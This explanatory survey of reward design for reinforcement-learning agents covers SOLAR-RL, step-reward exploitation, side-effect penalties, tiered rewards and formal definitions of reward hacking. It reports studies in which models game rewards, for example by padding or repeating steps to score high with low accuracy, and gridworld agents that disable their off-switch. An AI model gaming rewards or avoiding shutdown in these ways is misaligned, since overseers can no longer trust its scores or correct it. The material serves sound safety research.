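### *SOLAR-RL*: scoring actions against a recording

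*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on recorded demonstrations, without a live phone, to operate Android phones. At each recorded screen, the model proposes eight actions. The algorithm links the first proposals from every screen into one attempt, the second proposals into another, and so on. It scores each action against the recorded one.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Tap | exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two points |
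| Scroll | The same for the starting point, or 0 if the direction is wrong |
| Type text | Overlap between the two texts, from 0 to 1 |
| Open an app | 1 if the names are more than 0.9 similar, otherwise 0 |
| Wait, Back or Home | 1 if the type of action is the same, otherwise 0 |

The algorithm cuts off an attempt at its first invalid action. If T is the attempt's length and N the length of the recording, the attempt receives

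R = average action score + T/N + 1 for success

With a 10-step recording and an average score of 0.9, a complete attempt gets 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9, while an attempt that matches only the first four steps gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

A second formula turns this total into step rewards. It penalises the invalid action and raises the rewards of the valid steps before it so that all the rewards add up to R. If the penalty is 1, 2.3 is split across the four valid steps in the failed attempt, or about 0.58 each. In the complete attempt, 2.9 is split across ten steps, or 0.29 each. A correct step can therefore receive a higher reward in an attempt that later fails. The algorithm also assigns the total R to every step, which counteracts this effect.

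Because every screen comes from the recording and an attempt ends at its first mismatch, T can't exceed N. The ratio T/N is then the share of the recording the model has followed before its first error, so it encourages the model to follow the recording for longer. It would be a poor reward on a live phone, where attempts can have any length. If another model judged the actions and the average score stayed at 0.9, the same formula would give these totals:

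| Attempt on a live phone | T/N | R |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 6 steps by a shortcut | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Succeeds in 10 steps | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Succeeds in 20 steps | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Fails after 30 steps | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The shortcut earns the least reward, and a long failure earns as much as a slow success. Capping the ratio at 1 would remove the reward for extra steps but would still penalise the shortcut.

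The recorded version also penalises valid alternatives, and more severely. If the demonstrator pressed the Back button and the model taps the on-screen arrow, the action types differ and the attempt ends. The same happens if the model fills in a form in a different order. On the example grid, this rule would accept only one of the 225 shortest routes and cut off Agent B at its first move. This is a stricter form of the problem with copying a poor reference, because even an excellent reference excludes other good routes. Ending an attempt at its first error also prevents the model from learning to recover, although Zhou and colleagues identify repeated recovery as essential for long tasks.

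The reported results are strongest on tests that also compare actions with recordings. On the harder half of Android Control, a set of recorded phone tasks, the model matched 69.3% of steps, compared with 61.4% for the model it started from and 68.6% for the best competing model trained on recordings. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same model with ordinary GRPO, which levelled off at about 58 to 60% on recorded tasks of at least 14 steps, while the new method peaked at about 66%.

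Success on AndroidWorld depends on the final state of a live system, so an agent can take any route. The model completed 33.7% of the tasks. UI-Venus, also trained only on recordings but with almost four times as many steps, completed 49.1%, and GUI-Owl, trained with live interaction, completed 66.4%. Zhou and colleagues report no GRPO result on this test, so it is unclear how much their reward helps when the agent can choose its own route.

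### How models exploit step rewards

Step rewards give a model more ways to earn reward without solving the task. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a language model to score each step of a solution. When the reward included the average step score, the trained model wrote more and more steps. Under another reward rule, which had no penalty on steps, it wrote each solution as a single step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for giving the same criticisms as human reviewers learned to repeat one criticism many times. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

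Training on step scores alone, without checking the answer, can fail almost completely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models this way and obtained scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

Even adding an outcome reward may not prevent collapse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested an extra reward for correctly predicting what would happen next. Success fell from 17.9% to 0% in one model and from 42.9% to 0.7% in another setting. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain this. When every attempt in a group fails, only the prediction rewards differ, and the division magnifies even tiny differences to full size. Subtracting the average without dividing restored success to 52.9%, but a control without the prediction reward reached 57.9%, so the results don't show that the prediction reward helped.

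Other attempts had no effect. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried scores from a language model, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None provided a useful signal for any of three model sizes on either of two problem sets, and the designs that looked plausible for algebra did not suit logic.

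## Effects of actions that the goal does not mention

When the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, every other effect of the agent's actions is worth 0, including damage the designer would have ruled out if they had thought of it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent with such an objective might badly disrupt its surroundings for even a tiny advantage in its task. On the example grid, the agent can do damage without gaining any advantage.

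### A vase on the grid

Suppose a vase stands at (1,2) and breaks if the agent enters that cell. The agent has 3 shortest ways to get from the start to (1,2) and 3 from there to (2,4), so 9 of the 15 ways up the near side break the vase. Each of these can be followed by any of 15 ways down the far side, so 135 of the 225 shortest routes break it. All 225 earn the same progress reward of 14 and the same goal reward, so more training won't steer the agent towards the 90 harmless ones.

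The reference trajectory avoids the vase, so a closeness reward that compares positions protects the vase if the penalty for leaving the reference is large enough. But this penalty also discourages the other 89 harmless routes, and it can rank a harmful route above a harmless one. For example, an agent that goes two cells north, one east into the vase, two north and one east strays from the reference by a total of 2 cells. Agent B from the first section goes two cells east and then four north, which leaves the vase intact, but it strays by a total of 8 cells.

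Comparing the state of the vase works better. The designer adds "vase intact" to the agent's state and penalises the agent only when its value differs from the one in the recording. All 90 harmless routes then earn the same reward, and the other 135 are penalised.

This requires the designer to know that the vase matters. Suppose the demonstrator also left a cupboard open. The recording doesn't mark the intact vase as more important than the open cupboard, so an agent that has to match everything would open the cupboard too. A reference shows one acceptable set of effects, but not which of them matter. Several demonstrations narrow this down, since a cupboard that is open in only half of them is probably unimportant, but something all the demonstrators do may still be only a habit.

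### Measuring side effects without listing them

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to penalise damage in general. At every step the agent receives

reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A suitable β discourages unnecessary damage but allows damage the task requires, whereas a strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid both. For example, the penalty for breaking a vase should outweigh the few steps an agent saves by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs should be smaller than the reward for making an omelette.

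The measure d uses reachability. If N is the number of steps from state x to state y, the reachability of y from x is the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves, where γᵣ is a discount factor that may equal 1. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The grid with the vase has 61 states. The vase is intact in 30 of them, because the agent can't enter the vase's cell without breaking it, and broken in the other 31. An agent at (0,2) with an intact vase can still reach all 61 states. Once it steps east into the vase, it can never return to the 30 intact states, so with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is 30/61, or about 0.49. Other moves that don't reach the goal incur no penalty because the agent can walk back.

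Any positive β is enough here, because the harmless routes are just as short. If avoiding the vase took two extra steps and γ were 0.99, β would have to exceed about 0.04.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases, although not by much. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first adds about 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the eleventh less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this if the designer knows which states to favour.

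### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions and measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the best return available under auxiliary reward i after action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

reward = r − λ × penalty/scale

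For example, the grid could have two auxiliary rewards, with γ = 0.99. One gives 1 for every step with the vase intact, and the other gives 1 for every step in the corner at (0,4). The agent is at (0,2).

| Action | Best return, intact vase | Best return, corner | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 97.03 | 0 |
| North | 100 | 98.01 | 0.005 |
| East, into the vase | 1 | 96.06 | 0.507 |

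With λ = 0.67, the default in their experiments, moving north costs 0.003 and breaking the vase costs 0.34.

In this example the designer chose an auxiliary reward about the vase. Turner and colleagues instead drew 30 reward functions at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect in their crate-pushing task. Their explanation is that breaking something interferes with many objectives, so a random sample tends to include some of them.

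The penalty also applies to reaching the goal. If the goal ends the episode, the agent can earn nothing more under any auxiliary reward, so the penalty divided by its scale is 1, and the agent receives 1 − λ for success, where λ is the penalty's weight. In the experiments, agents with λ above 1 never finished. A designer who combines this method with a sparse goal must therefore choose λ from a narrow range.

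### What counts as the baseline

The obvious baseline is the state at the start of the episode, but it makes the agent responsible even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the starting state was the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under either measure, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change.

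One solution is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person then eats the sushi in both cases, and the agent receives no penalty. However, this *inaction baseline* can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

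The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes this incentive. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only, so the agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

But some effects take more than one step to appear. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and a single auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step it stays on. One step later, the agent is on whether or not it has disabled the switch, and if it hasn't, it still can. With γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the designer compared disabling the switch with being off. The designer can fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each alternative and comparing the results, but this requires a model of the environment.

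Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five small grids. The table shows whether the trained agent caused each side effect.

| Version of the penalty | Traps a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off-switch | Rescues a vase, then puts it back | Stops a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Starting-state baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
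| Inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise baseline, decreases only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise baseline, all changes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The full method penalises gains in ability as well as losses because of the off-switch. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that does nothing, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage avoiding shutdown. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains also discourages improvements the designer would welcome.

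Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised all changes. The baseline therefore seems to matter more than the choice between reachable states and auxiliary rewards. A badly chosen baseline can also make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. In the sushi and belt grids, agents without a penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98, where 1 is the desired behaviour, while those with a badly chosen baseline scored 0.

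These tests are also easier than real use, because Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and grid by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the true objective. A designer who could measure all the side effects well enough to do this could penalise them directly.

### Remaining objections

Doing nothing is not always safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses inaction as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car changes nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would need a different baseline for every task.

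Both measures also depend on how the designer describes the state. If the state includes only the agent's cell in the grid, breaking a vase leaves every state reachable and every auxiliary return unchanged, so the penalty is 0. Random auxiliary rewards don't help, because they are functions of the same description. The designer doesn't have to specify which variables matter, but the penalty can only reflect variables that are in the state.

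Newer work mostly varies these choices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, so the penalty no longer discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures how many goals humans can attain, whereas the older methods measure what the agent could do. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticise the lack of a principled way to choose λ. They adjust it during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones.

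### Penalising particular actions

For language-model agents, a designer can often list some forbidden actions and have a program check for them. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that programs detect bad actions, such as deleting a database, much more reliably than they detect progress.

Outcome rewards can't teach an agent to avoid harmful moves that the goal doesn't mention, such as breaking vases. If every attempt on the grid reaches the goal in 14 steps, the outcome rewards are all equal and GRPO gives each attempt a credit of 0, however many vases the agent broke. Penalizing the harmful attempts makes the rewards differ.

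Li and Shi trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do tasks by typing commands into a computer, with five runs per method. Adding the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so the agent was not simply doing less. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, which is too low to tell whether avoiding harm makes hard tasks harder. On simpler tasks that Li and Shi designed, success stayed high and violations fell to nearly zero. One of the two researchers works for a company that builds agents of this kind.

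When researchers trained the agent on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run, because the safest action was to do nothing. They recommend penalising specific actions but never a lack of progress, keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive, giving a small reward for the correct alternative, and showing the agent a few correct examples early on.

A penalty can also discourage useful actions that merely risk harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. With automatic error reports, agents instead seemed to keep helping and choose safer ways to do it.

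### Ranking goals, neutral states and obstacles

If the designer can list the states to avoid, the next problem is how large the penalty should be. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, divide states into obstacles, neutral background states and goals, where obstacles and goals end the episode. They require

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from moving through background states forever. The return from reaching the goal must be higher than this, and the return from hitting an obstacle must be lower.

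Even when the three rewards are in the right order, an agent can do best by breaking the vase on purpose. Suppose γ = 0.9, a background step gives −1, the goal gives 0, and breaking the vase gives −5 and ends the episode. The 14-step route to the goal has a return of −7.46. An agent that walks straight into the vase reaches it on the third step and has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 4.05 = −5.95, which is higher. The inequality requires a reward below −10 for breaking the vase. With −11, breaking it has a return of −10.81, which is lower than the return from reaching the goal.

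A tiered reward guarantees that the optimal policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it, whatever the environment's transition probabilities. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better on one of these at some time step. Zhou, Raman and colleagues sampled 1,000 random rewards with the right order on a small grid with lava, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies.

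Even with this guarantee, the designer has to decide how much risk to accept for a better chance of reaching the goal, which is often the hardest choice. If one policy reaches the goal 99% of the time and breaks the vase 1% of the time, while another reaches it 60% of the time and never breaks the vase, neither dominates. Treating a broken vase as the end of the episode is also artificial, since a real robot would carry on to the goal.

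The method extends to subgoals by adding more tiers, each with a penalty more than 1/(1 − γ) times as large as that of the tier above. With γ = 0.95, for example, six tiers can have rewards of 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1. In several grid tasks, agents learned faster with these rewards than with a constant penalty per step, and more tiers usually helped. When the researchers scaled the rewards to between −1 and 0 for a neural network, the upper tiers became almost indistinguishable, and in one task learning slowed with more than five tiers.

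All these rewards are 0 or negative, so waiting at a subgoal always lowers the agent's total reward. A positive reward for being at a subgoal can instead encourage the agent to stay there.

### When the agent stops at the means

A subgoal matters because of what it leads to. In the terms of the first section, it has a high value but little or no reward of its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that outcomes can be very bad when a reward function mixes value with reward.

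The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability ε at each step. The agent then enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The true objective is to maximize the average reward per step.

Let ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of 97.06 and the goal has a value of 99.03. The two values are close because the goal is only one step from the intermediate state.

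Now suppose the designer's reward is a mixture,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where V is the value and β is the degree of confusion between the two. With β = 0.05, the averages per step are as follows.

| Behaviour | True reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 3.90 |
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.97 | 1.02 |

The policy with the highest mixed reward stays at the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true objective. This happens in the example whenever β is above about 0.02.

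According to the theorem, for any minimum degree of confusion β, however small, every policy that maximises the mixed reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues (2025) prove this in an appendix to the extended version for ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For β = 0.05, this means ε below 0.017 and M above 3,600. The failure in the example occurs with M = 100, so these thresholds are sufficient but not necessary.

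Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and there must be high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. Changing the first condition makes a large difference. If ε is 0.5 instead of 0.01, the agent can return to the goal every four steps, and it stays at the intermediate state only if β exceeds about 0.58.

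A sparse goal that ends the episode is an extreme case of the first condition, because the agent can collect the reward only once. The cell next to the goal on the example grid meets the second condition, so an agent rewarded for its level of progress waits there.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and say that their definition of confusion, an exact weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict for real settings. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the mixed reward.

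Some evidence from larger tasks fits the pattern. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with a reward learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high there because climbing the ladder leads to the key. Aytar and colleagues used ordered checkpoints in the same game, and each checkpoint gave a reward only once, so their agents had no such reason to wait.

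Learned rewards are especially prone to this mistake. When people choose between two short clips, they consider where each is heading, but the standard method assumes that they compare only what happens within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and people choose by long-term value, the method learns V, up to a constant. This corresponds to β = 1. With ε = 0.01, the agent then stops at the intermediate state for any M above about 1.01.

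Potential-based shaping can use the same values safely because it rewards changes in them. In the three-state example, the potential does not change while an agent waits at the intermediate state, so the agent still receives −1 per step. Over a full cycle the changes cancel, so the average stays at 0.97 whatever the weight on the potential.

Shaping is safe partly because the agent still receives the true reward. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues, who replaced the reward altogether with the *advantage*, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s). The exact advantage preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained on a learned approximation did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. Unlike errors in a potential, which cancel along a trajectory, errors in a learned advantage can add up.

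## Testing a shaped reward before and during training

In most of the faults described so far, an unwanted behaviour has a higher return than a desired one. Finding such a pair takes only arithmetic, so the designer can look for one before training.

### Ranking sample trajectories

The designer first writes down the true objective precisely enough to compare any two trajectories. On the example grid, the objective could be to reach the goal within 200 steps, the sooner the better, with all failures equally bad. The designer then collects a few trajectories, including easy ways to fail, ranks them by the true objective and computes their returns under the shaped reward. A *reversal* is a pair of trajectories that the shaped reward ranks in the opposite order.

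The table uses a step limit of 200 and γ = 0.99, and every column includes the goal reward of 1. The forward-only reward adds 1 for each move that shortens the remaining route. The closeness reward adds 1 for each step that ends on a cell of the 14-step reference. The potential is minus the number of steps left, and 0 whenever an episode ends, including at the step limit. The detour is the 18-step route that turns back two cells above the goal.

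| Trajectory | True rank | Sparse | Forward moves only | Closeness | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct finish, 14 steps | 1 | 0.88 | 14.00 | 14.00 | 14.88 |
| Finish after the detour, 18 steps | 2 | 0.84 | 15.63 | 13.05 | 14.84 |
| Standing on the reference, at the start | 3 (tied) | 0 | 0 | 86.60 | 14.00 |
| Stepping back and forth beside the start | 3 (tied) | 0 | 43.52 | 86.60 | 14.00 |
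| Waiting at the dead end, (2,0) | 3 (tied) | 0 | 1.99 | 0 | 14.00 |

The forward-only reward produces three reversals. Stepping back and forth earns more than either finish. The detour also earns more than the direct route, because it contains 16 forward moves instead of 14 and its two backward moves carry no penalty. The closeness reward produces four reversals, because both ways of staying near the start earn more than both finishes. With the potential difference, every return is 14 higher than under the sparse reward, so the order is unchanged.

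Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the true ranking. The sparse and potential-based rewards each score 1, the forward-only reward scores 0.12, and the closeness reward scores −0.13.

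The trajectories must all start in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve their order only under this condition. On the grid, a one-step success from (6,1) has a shaped return of 2, while every failure from (0,0) has a return of 14, so comparing the two would make the shaping look faulty when it isn't.

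The test also depends on which trajectories the designer includes. Testing only these five would not reveal the earlier mistake of using progress as the potential and forgetting to set it to 0 at the step limit, because none of the three failures would earn more than 0.27. Adding a sixth trajectory, in which the agent waits at (6,1), would reveal it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling different kinds of behaviour, which they generated using agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200.

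Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners also chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The expert ranking behind the scores came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

Passing the test doesn't mean an agent can learn from the reward. The straight-line potential also passes, with every return exactly 6 above the sparse return, although it draws learners to the foot of the wall.

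### Audits of published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to other researchers' published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and studied 10 of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They mainly compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate the returns, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return.

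Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how easily a reward can favor crashing over staying parked. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing has a return of 3, while a parked car gets 0.

A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the probability p of a successful trip at which the reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. In an example from Knox's slides, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, so

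10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6

This reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards favours driving at about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was designed for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

A realistic crash penalty might teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true reward fixed but starting training with a smaller penalty, then raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

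These comparisons are part of a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping without a safety guarantee? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping. Of the 8 studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred the crash |
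| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Does it encourage a loophole that agents learn? | One car kept to the centre of the track when a better line was available |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Passenger comfort, for example |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs both count damage to the car |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | All 8 groups that described their process had done so |
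| Is the description of the task complete? | 9 of 10 papers left out necessary details |

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and it describes some of these checks as impractical to do by hand. The ranking test is the easiest to automate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes CARD, a system that uses a language model to write rewards. CARD keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward ranks the successes above the failures. This check would catch the back-and-forth agent on the grid but miss the detour, because the detour also succeeds.

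### Rewards that fit only one learner

Designers usually revise a reward after watching an agent train on it. Over many revisions, they can end up with a reward that works only with the algorithm and settings they used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this *overfitting* and tests how common it is.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true objective is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

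Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the agents' true performance. When they changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate, the new ranking was only weakly correlated with the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means an identical order). One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training with γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

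Many of the 5,196 functions were combinations no designer would choose, which could explain some of the disagreement. But for 107 functions written by experts, the correlations between pairs of four algorithms were also low, ranging from −0.08 to 0.25.

The experts were 30 people at four US research universities, mostly graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

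Of the 22 experts who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, a function they had abandoned did clearly better than the one they submitted. The threshold for "clearly" was low, at 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes (4 steps per episode), but some gaps were much larger. One expert abandoned a function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

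Many of the reward functions also specified the wrong task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted functions had an optimal policy that performed as well as the best policy for the true objective, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. The main cause was that 83% of the experts rewarded each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. One expert gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Rewarding an agent for its level of progress is the same mistake.

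Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable when the designer tunes only a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of the true objective. Both cases require a written objective that stays fixed while the shaping changes.

### What reward hacking means formally

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two rewards, such as the shaped reward and the true one. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

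J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Each of the five trajectories on the grid comes from some fixed policy, so a single reversal in the table is a reversal between policies and proves that the shaped reward is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are not hackable on the set of all policies, including random ones, only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best.

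Random policies can produce reversals even when deterministic policies can't. In one example, a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, but the designer's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, not the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no reversal is possible, because cleaning the kitchen adds only 1 to the true reward, which at most offsets skipping one counted room. If the robot can choose at random, the two rewards can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 under the designer's reward and 1.9 under the true one.

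The result means that a simplified reward that ignores some distinctions can't be safe for every policy. It doesn't rule out potential-based shaping, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does when its conditions hold.

The conclusion is more favourable for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any reward there is another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. If they do, any other reward can only keep the whole order, reverse it or make all the policies equal.

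The finite result guarantees that some safe simplification exists, but the designer's reward may not be one. Checking every policy is rarely possible. Even if the agent on the grid always takes the same action in a given cell, it has 4³⁰ possible policies, about 10¹⁸. Most policy-gradient algorithms also train stochastic policies, to which the impossibility result applies.

An agent may never exploit a hackable reward, because it may never find the policies that the reward ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, since it also counts policies that score badly under the shaped reward but well under the true one, which an agent is unlikely to find. They suggest ignoring cases where the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders but the policies' true returns differ only slightly.

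### What to log during training

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on a separate measure of what the designers wanted. To notice such a gap, the designer needs to record at least three things from each evaluation: the true success rate, the total from each reward term, and how and where episodes ended. Knox recommends plotting the shaped return and the true return on the same chart.

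| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The progress reward exceeds what one trip can earn (14 on the grid, without discounting) | The agent is repeating an advance that earns reward each time |
| Closeness is high, highest progress is flat and episodes run to the step limit | Staying on the reference is worth more than finishing |
| Progress jumps many points in one step | The agent's state has been matched to a later part of the reference |
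| Most failed episodes end at the same place, with a small measured distance to the goal | The distance measure leads into a dead end |
| Episodes get shorter, but success doesn't rise | Penalties make it worthwhile to quit |
| Every shaping term stays near 0 | The closeness scale is too small or a threshold too strict |
| Success rises and then falls, while the shaped return keeps rising | The agent has found a reversal that the ranking test missed |
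| Success is high, but damage is rising | The reward leaves out a side effect |

Skalse and colleagues also point to experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together before the true return dropped sharply, so early agreement between them is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

When the logs look suspicious, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded episode, changing it just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the corrected version has the higher return, the reward ranks the two correctly and the agent hasn't learned the right behaviour yet. The designer should compare discounted returns if the agent trains on them, because undiscounted totals can be higher for failed episodes than for successful ones even under a valid potential.

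The measure of true success needs checking too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of policies trained on automatically written rewards. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and they judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

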